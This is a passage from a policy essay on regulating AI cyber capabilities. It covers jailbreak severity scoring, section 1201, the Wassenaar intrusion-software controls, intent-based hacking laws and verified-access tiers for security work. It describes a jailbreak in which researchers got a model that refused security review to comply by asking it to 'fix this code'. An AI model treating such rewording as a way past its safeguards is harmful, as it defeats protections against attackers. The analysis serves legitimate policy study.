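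The discoverability score can change just as suddenly. If a researcher's confidential report leaks, the score rises although neither the model nor the technique has changed. The score is useful for deciding how quickly to respond, but it would be a poor basis for punishing the developer.

### Who would do the scoring

Developers who score jailbreaks of their own models have an obvious reason to score them low. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale owned by the companies it measures will lack credibility. It suggests that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security standards, should run the scale instead. OWASP is already developing a rival scale for AI vulnerabilities in general. The conflict of interest is real, although the article's author has a preference of his own, as a founding member of the OWASP project.

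The newsletter also recounts the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines. But a flaw with a high score may be on a machine that no attacker can reach, while criminals are already exploiting one with a lower score. CISA eventually replaced the deadlines with a decision process that considers more of the circumstances.

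A jailbreak has the same problem, because its danger depends on where the model runs, and none of the four axes records this directly. A jailbreak of a shop's customer-service chatbot may produce only unpleasant text, but the same jailbreak could do real damage if the model can change the settings of a company's live servers.

CAISI could do the scoring, since it has already tested both versions of Fable 5's filter, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order. It would be safer for the developer to give a provisional score within a day or two and for an independent laboratory to repeat the scoring. Both could publish their reasons without revealing the technique. If laboratories often disagreed by more than one level, the scale would not be ready for legal use, because one level is supposed to represent a severalfold difference.

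A regulator could still adopt the scale for limited purposes, such as requiring developers to report every jailbreak at CJS-3 or above within 72 hours. A wrong rating there would only create some paperwork. The scale could also make Lutnick's reserved power to restore the licence requirement more predictable, if Commerce promised not to use that power below CJS-4. Regulators should not use the scale alone to decide whether a model stays on sale, because its single number combines a judgement about attackers' skills with one about how long a secret will last.

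### Writing a prompt into law

A law banning the Amazon technique directly could forbid particular wording or a kind of request. Attackers can get round a ban on wording by rephrasing. A ban on asking a model to find and fix flaws in code would cover many of the rephrased requests, but it would also cover the hospital programmer's. She and a criminal might even paste in the same open-source program and type the same sentence.

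*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that providers decide whether to refuse a cyber request based on its content, and finds that current frontier models are inconsistent. A consistent content rule would be easier to test than a guess about the user's motives. But if a criminal and a programmer sent the same request, the provider would have to help both or refuse both.

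In June 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof doesn't show how much work it takes to find a successful prompt, so it isn't an argument against filters, which are useful if they make attacks slow and expensive. But a list of prompts in a statute is also a finite set of rules, and a legislature would take far longer to update it than the 18 days Anthropic took to train its new classifier.

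The law could instead let the provider set the filter's rules but require regular independent tests. The tester would try both harmful and harmless requests, and the provider would publish the error rate for each. These tests would have to be large. To show that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, a tester would need to try about 30,000 of them and have none blocked. The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites a trial of only 200 requests, in which Nvidia's moderation software blocked 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests and 2 to 5 per cent of helpful ones.

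### Jailbreaking and the law on digital locks

Another approach is to punish the person who writes the jailbreak. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, might seem to do this already. The Copyright Office reviews the law every three years and recommends temporary exemptions. In the 2024 review, researchers asked for an exemption that would let them test AI systems for bias and other harmful output without fear of being sued.

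The Office recommended against the exemption, mainly because it thought the researchers probably did not need one. A digital lock under section 1201 requires something like a password before it gives access to a work, whereas a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass through a filter. The Office also found no evidence that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. The user writes a sentence that passes the filter, without disabling it. The Office added that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts was "ill-defined".

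It reached a similar view of researchers who open new accounts after a ban. They may break their contract with the provider, but they log in with a valid password. Many of their difficulties came from the provider's power to close accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not change.

Bloomberg Law reported that the Library of Congress accepted the recommendation and left the exemption out of its rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law still welcomed the reasoning, because the Office had said that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. NTIA disagreed on one point, since it thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider gives its model, does circumvent a protection. The Office based its opinion on the evidence before it, and a court could decide otherwise.

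A legislature that wanted to punish jailbreaking would therefore be safer writing a new offence than relying on section 1201. But if it banned prompts designed to obtain an answer that the provider's safeguards would block, the provider would decide what was criminal each time it retrained its classifier. Under such a law, when Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August, it would have made lawful many questions that had been risky the day before.

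The offence could also catch people the filter blocked by mistake. A programmer blocked this way will often rephrase her question and try again, as a jailbreaker does. A narrower law could require proof that the user intended to break into a system without permission. But existing computer-crime laws usually let prosecutors charge someone who carries out or attempts such a break-in, whatever that person typed into a model.

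### Users' speech and privacy

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic can decline to answer a question. A statute listing forbidden questions would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict speech based on its content. The government could argue that a prompt is partly an instruction to a machine and that it regulates only what the instruction does, as the court in *Junger* allowed for source code. This argument is strongest when the prompt tells an agent to attack a live system, and much weaker when someone asks about flaws in code and receives only an explanation.

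Informal pressure can have a similar effect without a statute. Anthropic trained the new classifier in close cooperation with officials while its product was off the market and Commerce was deciding whether to lift the licence requirement. No published evidence shows that officials dictated what the filter should block. But users whose harmless coding questions it blocked had no government rule to challenge in court.

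Enforcing a law on prompts would also require the provider to examine everyone's requests, usually by machine, to find the few forbidden ones, and to keep some of them as evidence. If the state required companies to search for evidence of crimes, US courts might treat them as agents of the government, and constitutional limits on searches would then apply. In the base-rate example, if the provider reported every blocked request, the police would receive 99,990 reports about innocent requests and 990 about malicious ones.

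### Models that people run themselves

None of this would stop the criminal in the earlier example, who runs an open-weight model without a provider. A ban would still apply to him, but the police would normally learn of his prompts only if they seized his computer after an attack.

Researchers already use open models partly for this freedom. In the 2024 proceeding, the US Copyright Office cited evidence that independent safety testing had concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers could run them locally without risking their accounts. Strict rules for hosted models would give other users, including defenders tired of blocked requests, the same reason to switch to open models. If people run models on their own machines, a government would have to monitor what they type there to enforce a ban on prompts.

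## Hacking tools: the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments were trying to control hacking software that people run on their own machines long before anyone could download an AI model for hacking, mainly by regulating the trade in these tools. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to require export licences for the systems behind "intrusion software". The United States took more than eight years to write the agreement into law because the wording covered so much of defenders' everyday work.

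The Arrangement has no power to enforce its lists. Members change them by consensus at a meeting each December, and each government then writes the changes into national law in its own way. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not. The lists are still in use, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records another update.

### What the 2013 entry controls

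During the Arab Spring, activists learned that repressive governments were using Western spyware to read dissidents' messages and intercept their webcams. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how campaigners pressed for limits on this trade and how Britain and France then negotiated the new controls. Export Law Blog traces the part on intrusion software to a British proposal.

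A program must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its maker must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a computer's "protective countermeasures". It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Suppose a hospital clerk opens an infected document. The file makes the document reader jump from its own instructions to ones that an attacker has hidden in the file. Operating systems try to prevent this by refusing to run code from memory reserved for data and by placing programs at unpredictable addresses. Malware that gets past these defences and runs the attacker's instructions is intrusion software. The definition leaves out debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

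Members controlled the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. One practical reason is that victims' machines contain copies of it. If it were controlled, a journalist with an infected laptop would be exporting it whenever she flew abroad. According to Just Security, the drafters also wanted to separate exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, from surveillance products, which need far more staff and supporting software.

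Anderson, in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, worked out from brochures and manuals which products the entry covered. Many came from two companies that sold to police and intelligence agencies, FinFisher and Hacking Team:

| Product | What it does | Status under the 2013 entry |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy, or Hacking Team's RCS, on the target's device | Secretly collects data and carries out orders | Not controlled |
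| FinSpy Agent, RCS Console | Lets an officer operate the spyware | Controlled |
| FinFly ISP | Delivers the spyware over a network | Controlled |
| FinUSB | Delivers the spyware to a device within reach | Controlled |
| Metasploit, a penetration-testing program | Uses exploits to gain remote access | Exempt as generally available software |
| Retail spyware for watching a spouse or child | Monitors a phone or computer | Exempt as generally available software |

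Anderson read the entry as narrow, covering products with little use outside police and intelligence work. These products also suited export control because they depended on their sellers for updates and technical support, so a seller could notice if the spyware moved to another country.

The technology clause was the weak point of this design because it covered knowledge of how to build intrusion software. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that the controls implicitly concerned vulnerabilities and exploits, which had not been regulated before. Anderson urged governments not to read the clause that way.

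### The American proposal of 2015

BIS proposed broad controls in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The controlled items included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would presume against granting a licence for anything that supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

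The United Kingdom had implemented the same entry much more narrowly. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the British rules did not affect vulnerability reporting or attempt to control exploits. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* reports an assurance that the controls were not meant for exploits, but warns that the proposed US rules lacked clear protection for research.

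Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave BIS a list of defensive work that its wording would cover:

- Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed environment where they can study it. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software.
- Cisco had released a tool that attacked the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the decryption key, so victims could get their files back. The tool itself met the definition of intrusion software.
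- Some programs search for flaws and automatically write an exploit for each, which proves to the owner that the flaw is dangerous.
- Conference speakers teach private courses on exploitation, often to foreign students, and do not publish the materials.

Many of Bratus's own graduate students were foreign, so discussing confidential research with them could have been a deemed export.

BIS replied to such concerns in a list of questions and answers. It said researchers could send samples of exploits abroad and describe the cause of a flaw without a licence. They would need a licence to share unpublished information on making an exploit work reliably against a computer's protections. Bratus objected that manufacturers need this information because they give low priority to flaws that existing protections stop.

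Suppose the hospital programmer, working in the United States, had found a flaw in a scanner made in Germany. Under the proposal, she could have sent the manufacturer a sample exploit, but might have needed a licence to explain how it got past the scanner's protections. US export law does not cover published information, so she could have avoided the licence by publishing her explanation. But then criminals could have read it before the manufacturer repaired the scanner.

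Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, for emails, bug reports and some conversations. BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 58 minutes per application. At that rate, ten thousand applications would take nearly 9,700 hours, about five years of one person's working time, not counting the wait for an answer.

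Google had a commercial interest in fewer controls, and its figure was a prediction. But Bratus's examples did not depend on that figure. BIS had said it knew of no defensive products that the rule would cover except penetration-testing tools, and Bratus named several others.

### Eighteen months of renegotiation

BIS received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed altogether. That December the other Wassenaar members refused even to narrow the wording, but they agreed to changes a year later.

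The American delegation included Katie Moussouris, who had set up programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay researchers for reporting flaws. She writes in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that paperwork under the old wording could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, by days or weeks. Responders in different countries had to exchange the attackers' software and their own analysis of it during the attack.

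The 2017 text replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". A sandbox that only runs malware and exchanges messages with it no longer fits the entry easily, while a console for directing spyware still does. The members also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, and software that only provides authorised updates.

The exemptions release an item from control because of its intended use, a method Moussouris called "end-use decontrol" in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*. She said arms-control officials dislike this method because they consider it easy to get around. A spyware seller can claim to be reporting a flaw. The definitions limit such claims by requiring that the information go to people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident.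 This requirement also excludes researchers who exchange techniques before anyone has a particular flaw to fix.

Members did not change the definition of intrusion software itself. Symantec, a security company, told CyberScoop that the definition's "vast over-breadth" was still the basic problem.

### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the revised entry in October 2021, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), and the controls took effect on 7 March 2022. BIS paired them with License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the recipient and purpose qualify. The version in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026, would treat an American penetration-testing tool that falls under the entry as follows:

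| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| A software company in France | Yes |
| A civil hospital in China | Yes |
| A private software company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A ministry in China | No |
| Anyone in Iran | No |
| Anyone who the exporter has reason to know will use it on a system without the owner's permission | No |

The hospital qualifies because BIS gives favourable treatment to medical institutions, banks, insurers and subsidiaries of American companies. The exception for disclosure does not cover the ministry. An American company could still send the ministry technical information for fixing a flaw, because the 2017 exemption for technology applies to every kind of recipient, but it would need a licence to send the tool.

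The last row is the closest that export law comes to a test of purpose. It depends on what the exporter knows, and BIS expects exporters to follow its general guidance on knowing their customers. BIS soon had to extend this test to the exception for encryption products. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) explains that a seller could otherwise have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under that easier exception.

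BIS estimated that the whole country would file 170 additional licence applications a year, far fewer than Google had once predicted for itself alone. It put the annual paperwork at 84 hours and $2,520. BIS received only 12 comments this time. One commenter called the paperwork figure a gross underestimate because the rule's complexity would raise compliance costs, but nobody gave BIS a better figure. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the exception as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

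One commenter warned that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher had government connections before discussing a flaw with him. The requirement slows cooperation with the researchers who are hardest to check, but BIS kept it because a government that cannot buy a tool could otherwise send someone to obtain it.

### What happened to the spyware trade

The controls were meant for companies such as Hacking Team and FinFisher, and they have had mixed results against both. In July 2015 a hacker stole a large archive of internal emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company. The emails showed that it had sold to governments with poor human-rights records, including Sudan's. By then the EU had put intrusion-software systems on its control list, and Italy had given the company a general export licence. Italy withdrew that licence in 2016 and made the company apply for individual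 ones.

FinFisher, a German company, became insolvent in 2022. The following year prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former executives with selling spyware to Turkish intelligence without an export licence, allegedly through a Bulgarian company. Because the export required a licence, prosecutors could bring charges without having to prove what Turkish officials did with the spyware. But the charges came about eight years after the alleged sale in 2015.

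Israel is not a member of the Arrangement, but Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. The Israeli company NSO Group needed government licences to export its Pegasus spyware, yet researchers still found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries. Licensing lets officials refuse a sale, but they may value good relations with the customer more than the rights of the people the customer watches.

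Hinck notes that European companies' sales to Middle Eastern dictators continued to come to light after the EU adopted the controls. A fair assessment would also count the sales that companies abandoned or governments refused, but there is little public evidence on either. In 2021 the EU added a rule based more directly on how products are used. A company now needs a licence to export unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the authorities tell it that they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

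Anderson found that the entry, as originally written, would not cover retail spyware or deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Censors use this equipment, but network operators also use it to store popular content closer to users and to block attacks.

### Moussouris on the Fable 5 order

The Wassenaar entry covers software specially designed or modified to generate, direct or deliver intrusion software. Fable 5 would not fit it well, because a model that also translates and writes essays was not specially designed for that purpose. The entry would be much more likely to cover an open-weight model that a company had fine-tuned only to write exploits for spyware, because the company would have modified the model for a controlled purpose.

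Anthropic privately showed Moussouris the Amazon team's paper. While the order was still in force, she described the paper in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

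Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairs. She compared the order with the 2013 wording and said both harmed defenders because they were too broad. Anthropic's later filter partly supports her argument, since it blocked the technique but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Her claim that the order did nothing to impede attackers is harder to support, because it depends on how broad the jailbreak was, which is disputed.

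She had also signed the open letter against the order, so she was an advocate as well as an expert witness. But the comparison with ACE supports her point about breadth. In June 2026 an American company could send a controlled penetration-testing tool to a French hospital without applying for a licence, while Commerce's letter, as Anthropic read it, required a licence for the same hospital to use Fable 5.

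### Criminal laws based on purpose and permission

Export controls depend mostly on what a tool is and where it goes, but criminal law can also depend on what a person intends to do with it. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to punish people who make, sell or obtain a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if they intend it to be used for such a crime. The article expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

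Under British law, liability for supplying hacking tools depends almost entirely on what the supplier intends or believes. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply any "article", including any program or electronic data, intending that someone will use it for computer crime or "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. Because the offence doesn't depend on a list of tools, someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model and sold it to criminal hackers could commit it, even though Parliament wrote the section long before such models existed.

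Germany took the opposite approach in 2007. Section 202c of its Criminal Code punishes preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Security researchers feared that the law covered their own tools, and some took theirs offline. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a Linux user challenged the law in the Constitutional Court.

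The court dismissed their complaints in May 2009 because it read the section narrowly enough to exclude their work. It held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with the intention of committing these crimes, not merely because it is useful for them. Objective facts, such as the program's design or the way its seller advertises it, must show that intention. The court also took the user's purpose into account, although the law had seemed to be about tools. Even a tester who obtains real malware commits no offence if he wants it for work that the system's owner has approved.

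The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends chiefly on authorisation. It punishes people who access a computer without permission or go beyond the permission they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he did so for an improper reason.

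The statute therefore does not cover the sergeant, who had permission but a corrupt purpose. It does cover a researcher who breaks into a hospital's server uninvited, even if the purpose is to warn the hospital about a flaw. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research, but the policy does not change the statute or stop the hospital from suing.

The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, and it joined the Budapest Convention with a reservation to part of Article 6. Prosecutors can instead charge a supplier with conspiracy or with helping a customer break into computers. The June 2026 executive order made AI-enabled computer crime a priority for them.

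### Proving intent before an attack

An intent test avoids much of the over-inclusion that nearly defeated the Wassenaar entry. If the hospital programmer and a criminal download the same exploit tool on the same day, a ban on the tool covers both of them, while a law that requires criminal intent covers only the criminal. But until the criminal attacks someone, the police can't tell the two downloads apart.

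Prosecutors often have to wait until a tool is used before its seller's intent becomes clear. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, sold a service that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working. He pleaded guilty to offences that included supplying an article for computer crime. When a court sentenced him in 2017, his own records showed more than 1.7 million attacks. In the United States, Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, on a forum popular with hackers. He had presented it as a legitimate tool, but in 2017 he pleaded guilty and admitted he knew some customers would use it to break into computers.

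A law like section 3A is also hard to apply to a supplier with many customers. Suppose a company sells a testing tool to 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of misusing it. Misuse is unlikely in any single sale, but the company will almost certainly have at least one criminal customer, since the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the law applies to sales as a whole, it could criminalise the sale of every popular security tool. If it applies to each sale separately, the company is safe from liability until it learns something that suggests a particular buyer is likely to misuse the tool.

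The provider of a hosted model is in the same position but has far more customers. If a user falsely tells the model that he is testing his own system, the lie would be useful evidence at his trial, but only after the attack had taken place.

Permission is easier to check in advance because someone else grants it. A penetration tester usually has a contract that names the systems he may attack and the dates, and a provider or regulator can ask the systems' owner to confirm it. That check would have excluded researchers working without an invitation as well as criminals. It also covers only the work in the contract, so a tester with permission from one hospital can use the same tool against another the following week.

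## Cybersecurity tasks and users: verified access to restricted functions

Anthropic and OpenAI already check who their users are before they allow the riskiest security work. Each company offers the same model with different permissions, so an approved penetration tester can get help with a task that the filters block for everyone else. A law could similarly restrict a list of tasks to verified users. Such a law would depend less than a filter does on inferring a user's purpose from a few lines of code.

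### One model with several sets of permissions

Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, went to members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had set up in April for organisations that secure the most critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a second programme from the same months, for vetted security professionals. On 6 October the company merged the two into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences.)

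Anthropic measured how much the permissions change. It set Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, each with several stages, and let it try each one five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
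| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders Through* (2026), almost the same as the 68 per cent under Red Team Access. Regulators can distinguish these versions with a rule about permissions, but not with a single capability threshold.

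Anthropic ran the test itself and used only attack scenarios, so the results don't measure how often Defense Access interrupts honest work. The four successes also suggest that a persistent attacker could get through. If each attempt had an 8 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with Defense Access who tried ten times would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a string of blocked requests could prompt Anthropic to look at the account, but only if it monitors approved users too.

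OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. Organisations with Red access get fewer refusals from Astra than the public does. Under the rules OpenAI published in late November, most Blue users still had the standard safeguards on Astra and got fewer refusals only from other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

OpenAI also trains separate models for this work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company built GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further for cybersecurity. A law that regulated only the loosening of filters would not cover such a model, because the extra ability is in the weights.

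The best evidence for selective access comes from Glasswing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Counting those from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, more than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated critical or high. The members reported these figures themselves and sorted their findings differently. Anthropic also counted discoveries rather than repairs, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. Even so, defenders would have found far fewer flaws if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone.

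### Four kinds of security work

A law on tasks needs a way to sort them. In July Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to recognise:

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's public servers; finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
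| Benign | Repairing known flaws; analysing security logs | Allow |

The prohibited tasks either help attackers far more than defenders or can cause severe harm. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of them, such as testing whether a program can evade antivirus software. It planned to block the high-risk tasks until it could better restrict them to people it trusted. The October tiers are its first full attempt to restrict access in this way.

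Finding a flaw is high-risk dual use if other widely available models could not easily find the same flaw, and low-risk dual use if they could. The hospital programmer's request could therefore become more acceptable because a competitor had released a better model. A provider that retrains its classifier every few weeks can work with this definition, but a user whom the law might punish needs to know which category her request falls into before she makes it.

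Parts of the list have already changed. In July, Anthropic classified taking malware apart to study it as benign. By October, it warned that the filters on its public models might interrupt malware analysis, and it listed the task under Defense Access. Perhaps Anthropic changed its mind, or its classifier could not distinguish studying malware from writing it. A statute that copied the July table would have been out of date within three months.

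### How a user gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
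| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid account, a government identity document and a description of her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Ordinary code review and fixing known flaws need no approval, so the hospital programmer has to apply only if her work goes beyond this or the filters keep interfering with it.

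Anthropic asks for much more before it grants Red Team Access. A testing firm has to show one of these, in its own name:

- permission to assign the public numbers by which security staff identify flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- recent public credit for finding a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or the British CHECK scheme

A smaller firm without any of them can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers, and provides a recent redacted contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every applicant for this tier must also declare certain security measures, including staff background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic.

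Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used. Some uses are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on account security. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and log in with a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check also includes a government document. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

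According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, checks each organisation that applies, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Red requires a separate approval, and the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further one. One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives OpenAI wide discretion to choose between equally honest firms.

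### An exploit to prove a flaw

Suppose a hospital's patient-records software has a flaw that might let an intruder in. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit and see whether it works. Three people might want to do this.

A tester whose firm the hospital has hired has the best claim, because her contract names the server. Her firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, which includes exploit development. But Anthropic's tiers cover only work on a member's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients. Its staff must then run the model themselves and give the hospital only a finished report. OpenAI excludes security services for outside customers from ordinary Daybreak access and directs firms like hers to a partner programme, which its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes.

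An unaffiliated researcher might test the same software on her own computer, where she endangers nobody. Anthropic would let her check whether a flaw is real under Defense Access, but it reserves exploit development for organisations, and she often can't confirm a flaw without developing an exploit. OpenAI draws the line elsewhere, placing "exploit validation" itself in Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for.

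Security researchers can use AI models to find flaws that companies then fix. Mondaq cites a Wired report that Ian Carroll, a member of the earlier version of Anthropic's programme, used Claude Opus 4.7 to find and confirm a flaw in the systems of Front Gate Tickets, which sells tickets for most large US music festivals. An attacker could have used the flaw to issue free tickets and expose customer records. Carroll reported it, and the company said it fixed the problem within a day and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

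A criminal would want the same exploit and could send the same request as the other two. If he had no record and a genuine passport, he could pass an identity check and claim to be a researcher. The check would give the police a name if he attacked the hospital, which might deter him, but the provider still wouldn't know what he intended. The researcher and the criminal are hard to tell apart in advance, which is presumably why both companies keep individuals out of the upper tier.

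### What a statute would have to supply

A statute of this kind would list restricted tasks and forbid providers from offering them to users without accreditation. The list should be short, to avoid covering as much defensive work as the first Wassenaar wording did. Writing working exploits and testing live systems are good candidates, while reading and repairing code should stay open to everyone. An agency could keep the list, date each version and consult testers before changing it. A milder statute could let providers decide who gets access and protect them from liability if they had checked the user properly.

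Somebody then has to accredit the users. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies when it accepts a CREST or CHECK accreditation, so a government would not have to build a system from nothing. It could recognise several bodies, and one certificate would then count with every provider. At present each provider decides alone, and their decisions can conflict. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, 

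a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher writes that Anthropic approved him at once, while OpenAI refused him even though he had passed Persona's identity check. OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. This is one frustrated customer's account, and he suspected a software fault rather than a judgement about him. A shared certificate would spare people such contradictions, though a wrong refusal would then shut them out everywhere.

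A certificate for the tester does not cover the individual test, so the statute could also require the system owner's authorisation, which testing contracts usually contain already. When an agent tests a live server, software can compare the server's address with the authorisation and stop the agent if they don't match. This won't work for code that someone pastes into a chat. The code may come from an open-source library that runs in thousands of hospitals, and no single owner can give permission for all of them.

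The records need careful limits, because a tester's prompts may describe flaws that her client has not yet repaired. Anthropic requires data retention in all three tiers, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. A statute could require the provider to keep only the user's identity, the certificate, the authorisation and the time. The testing firm would keep the prompts, and a court could order the firm to produce them.

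Refused applicants have few ways to object. In August OpenAI wrote that its verification "does not support retries or appeals". It later allowed a second attempt in some cases, but its support staff still cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also withdrew some individuals' access after fixing its own technical fault, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

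Private companies may run their programmes this way, but a state that made accreditation compulsory would be deciding who can practise a profession. It would owe a refused tester a reason, a deadline and a review by someone who did not make the first decision. Detailed reasons could help impostors improve their applications, so the accrediting body could say which requirement the applicant failed without revealing how it detects false documents. It should also be able to suspend an account immediately when it suspects an attack, and hear the appeal afterwards.

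Accreditation also has to work across borders. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing organisations, including the legal environment where they operate, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities, and the risk that a government compels access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Governments could recognise each other's accrediting bodies, so that an American provider would accept a French certificate. Few governments would recognise a body in a country that shelters ransomware gangs, so honest defenders there would still lack access.

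### Honest users who are shut out

As with the filter on prompts, a careful check can refuse many more honest people than criminals. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are criminals, and the check admits 95 per cent of the honest applicants and 2 per cent of the criminals. It refuses 98 criminals and 4,995 honest people, or about 51 honest people for each criminal it keeps out. Most of these honest people lose little, because they can still use the public model. But a professional penetration tester who is refused could lose work to a competitor with better tools.

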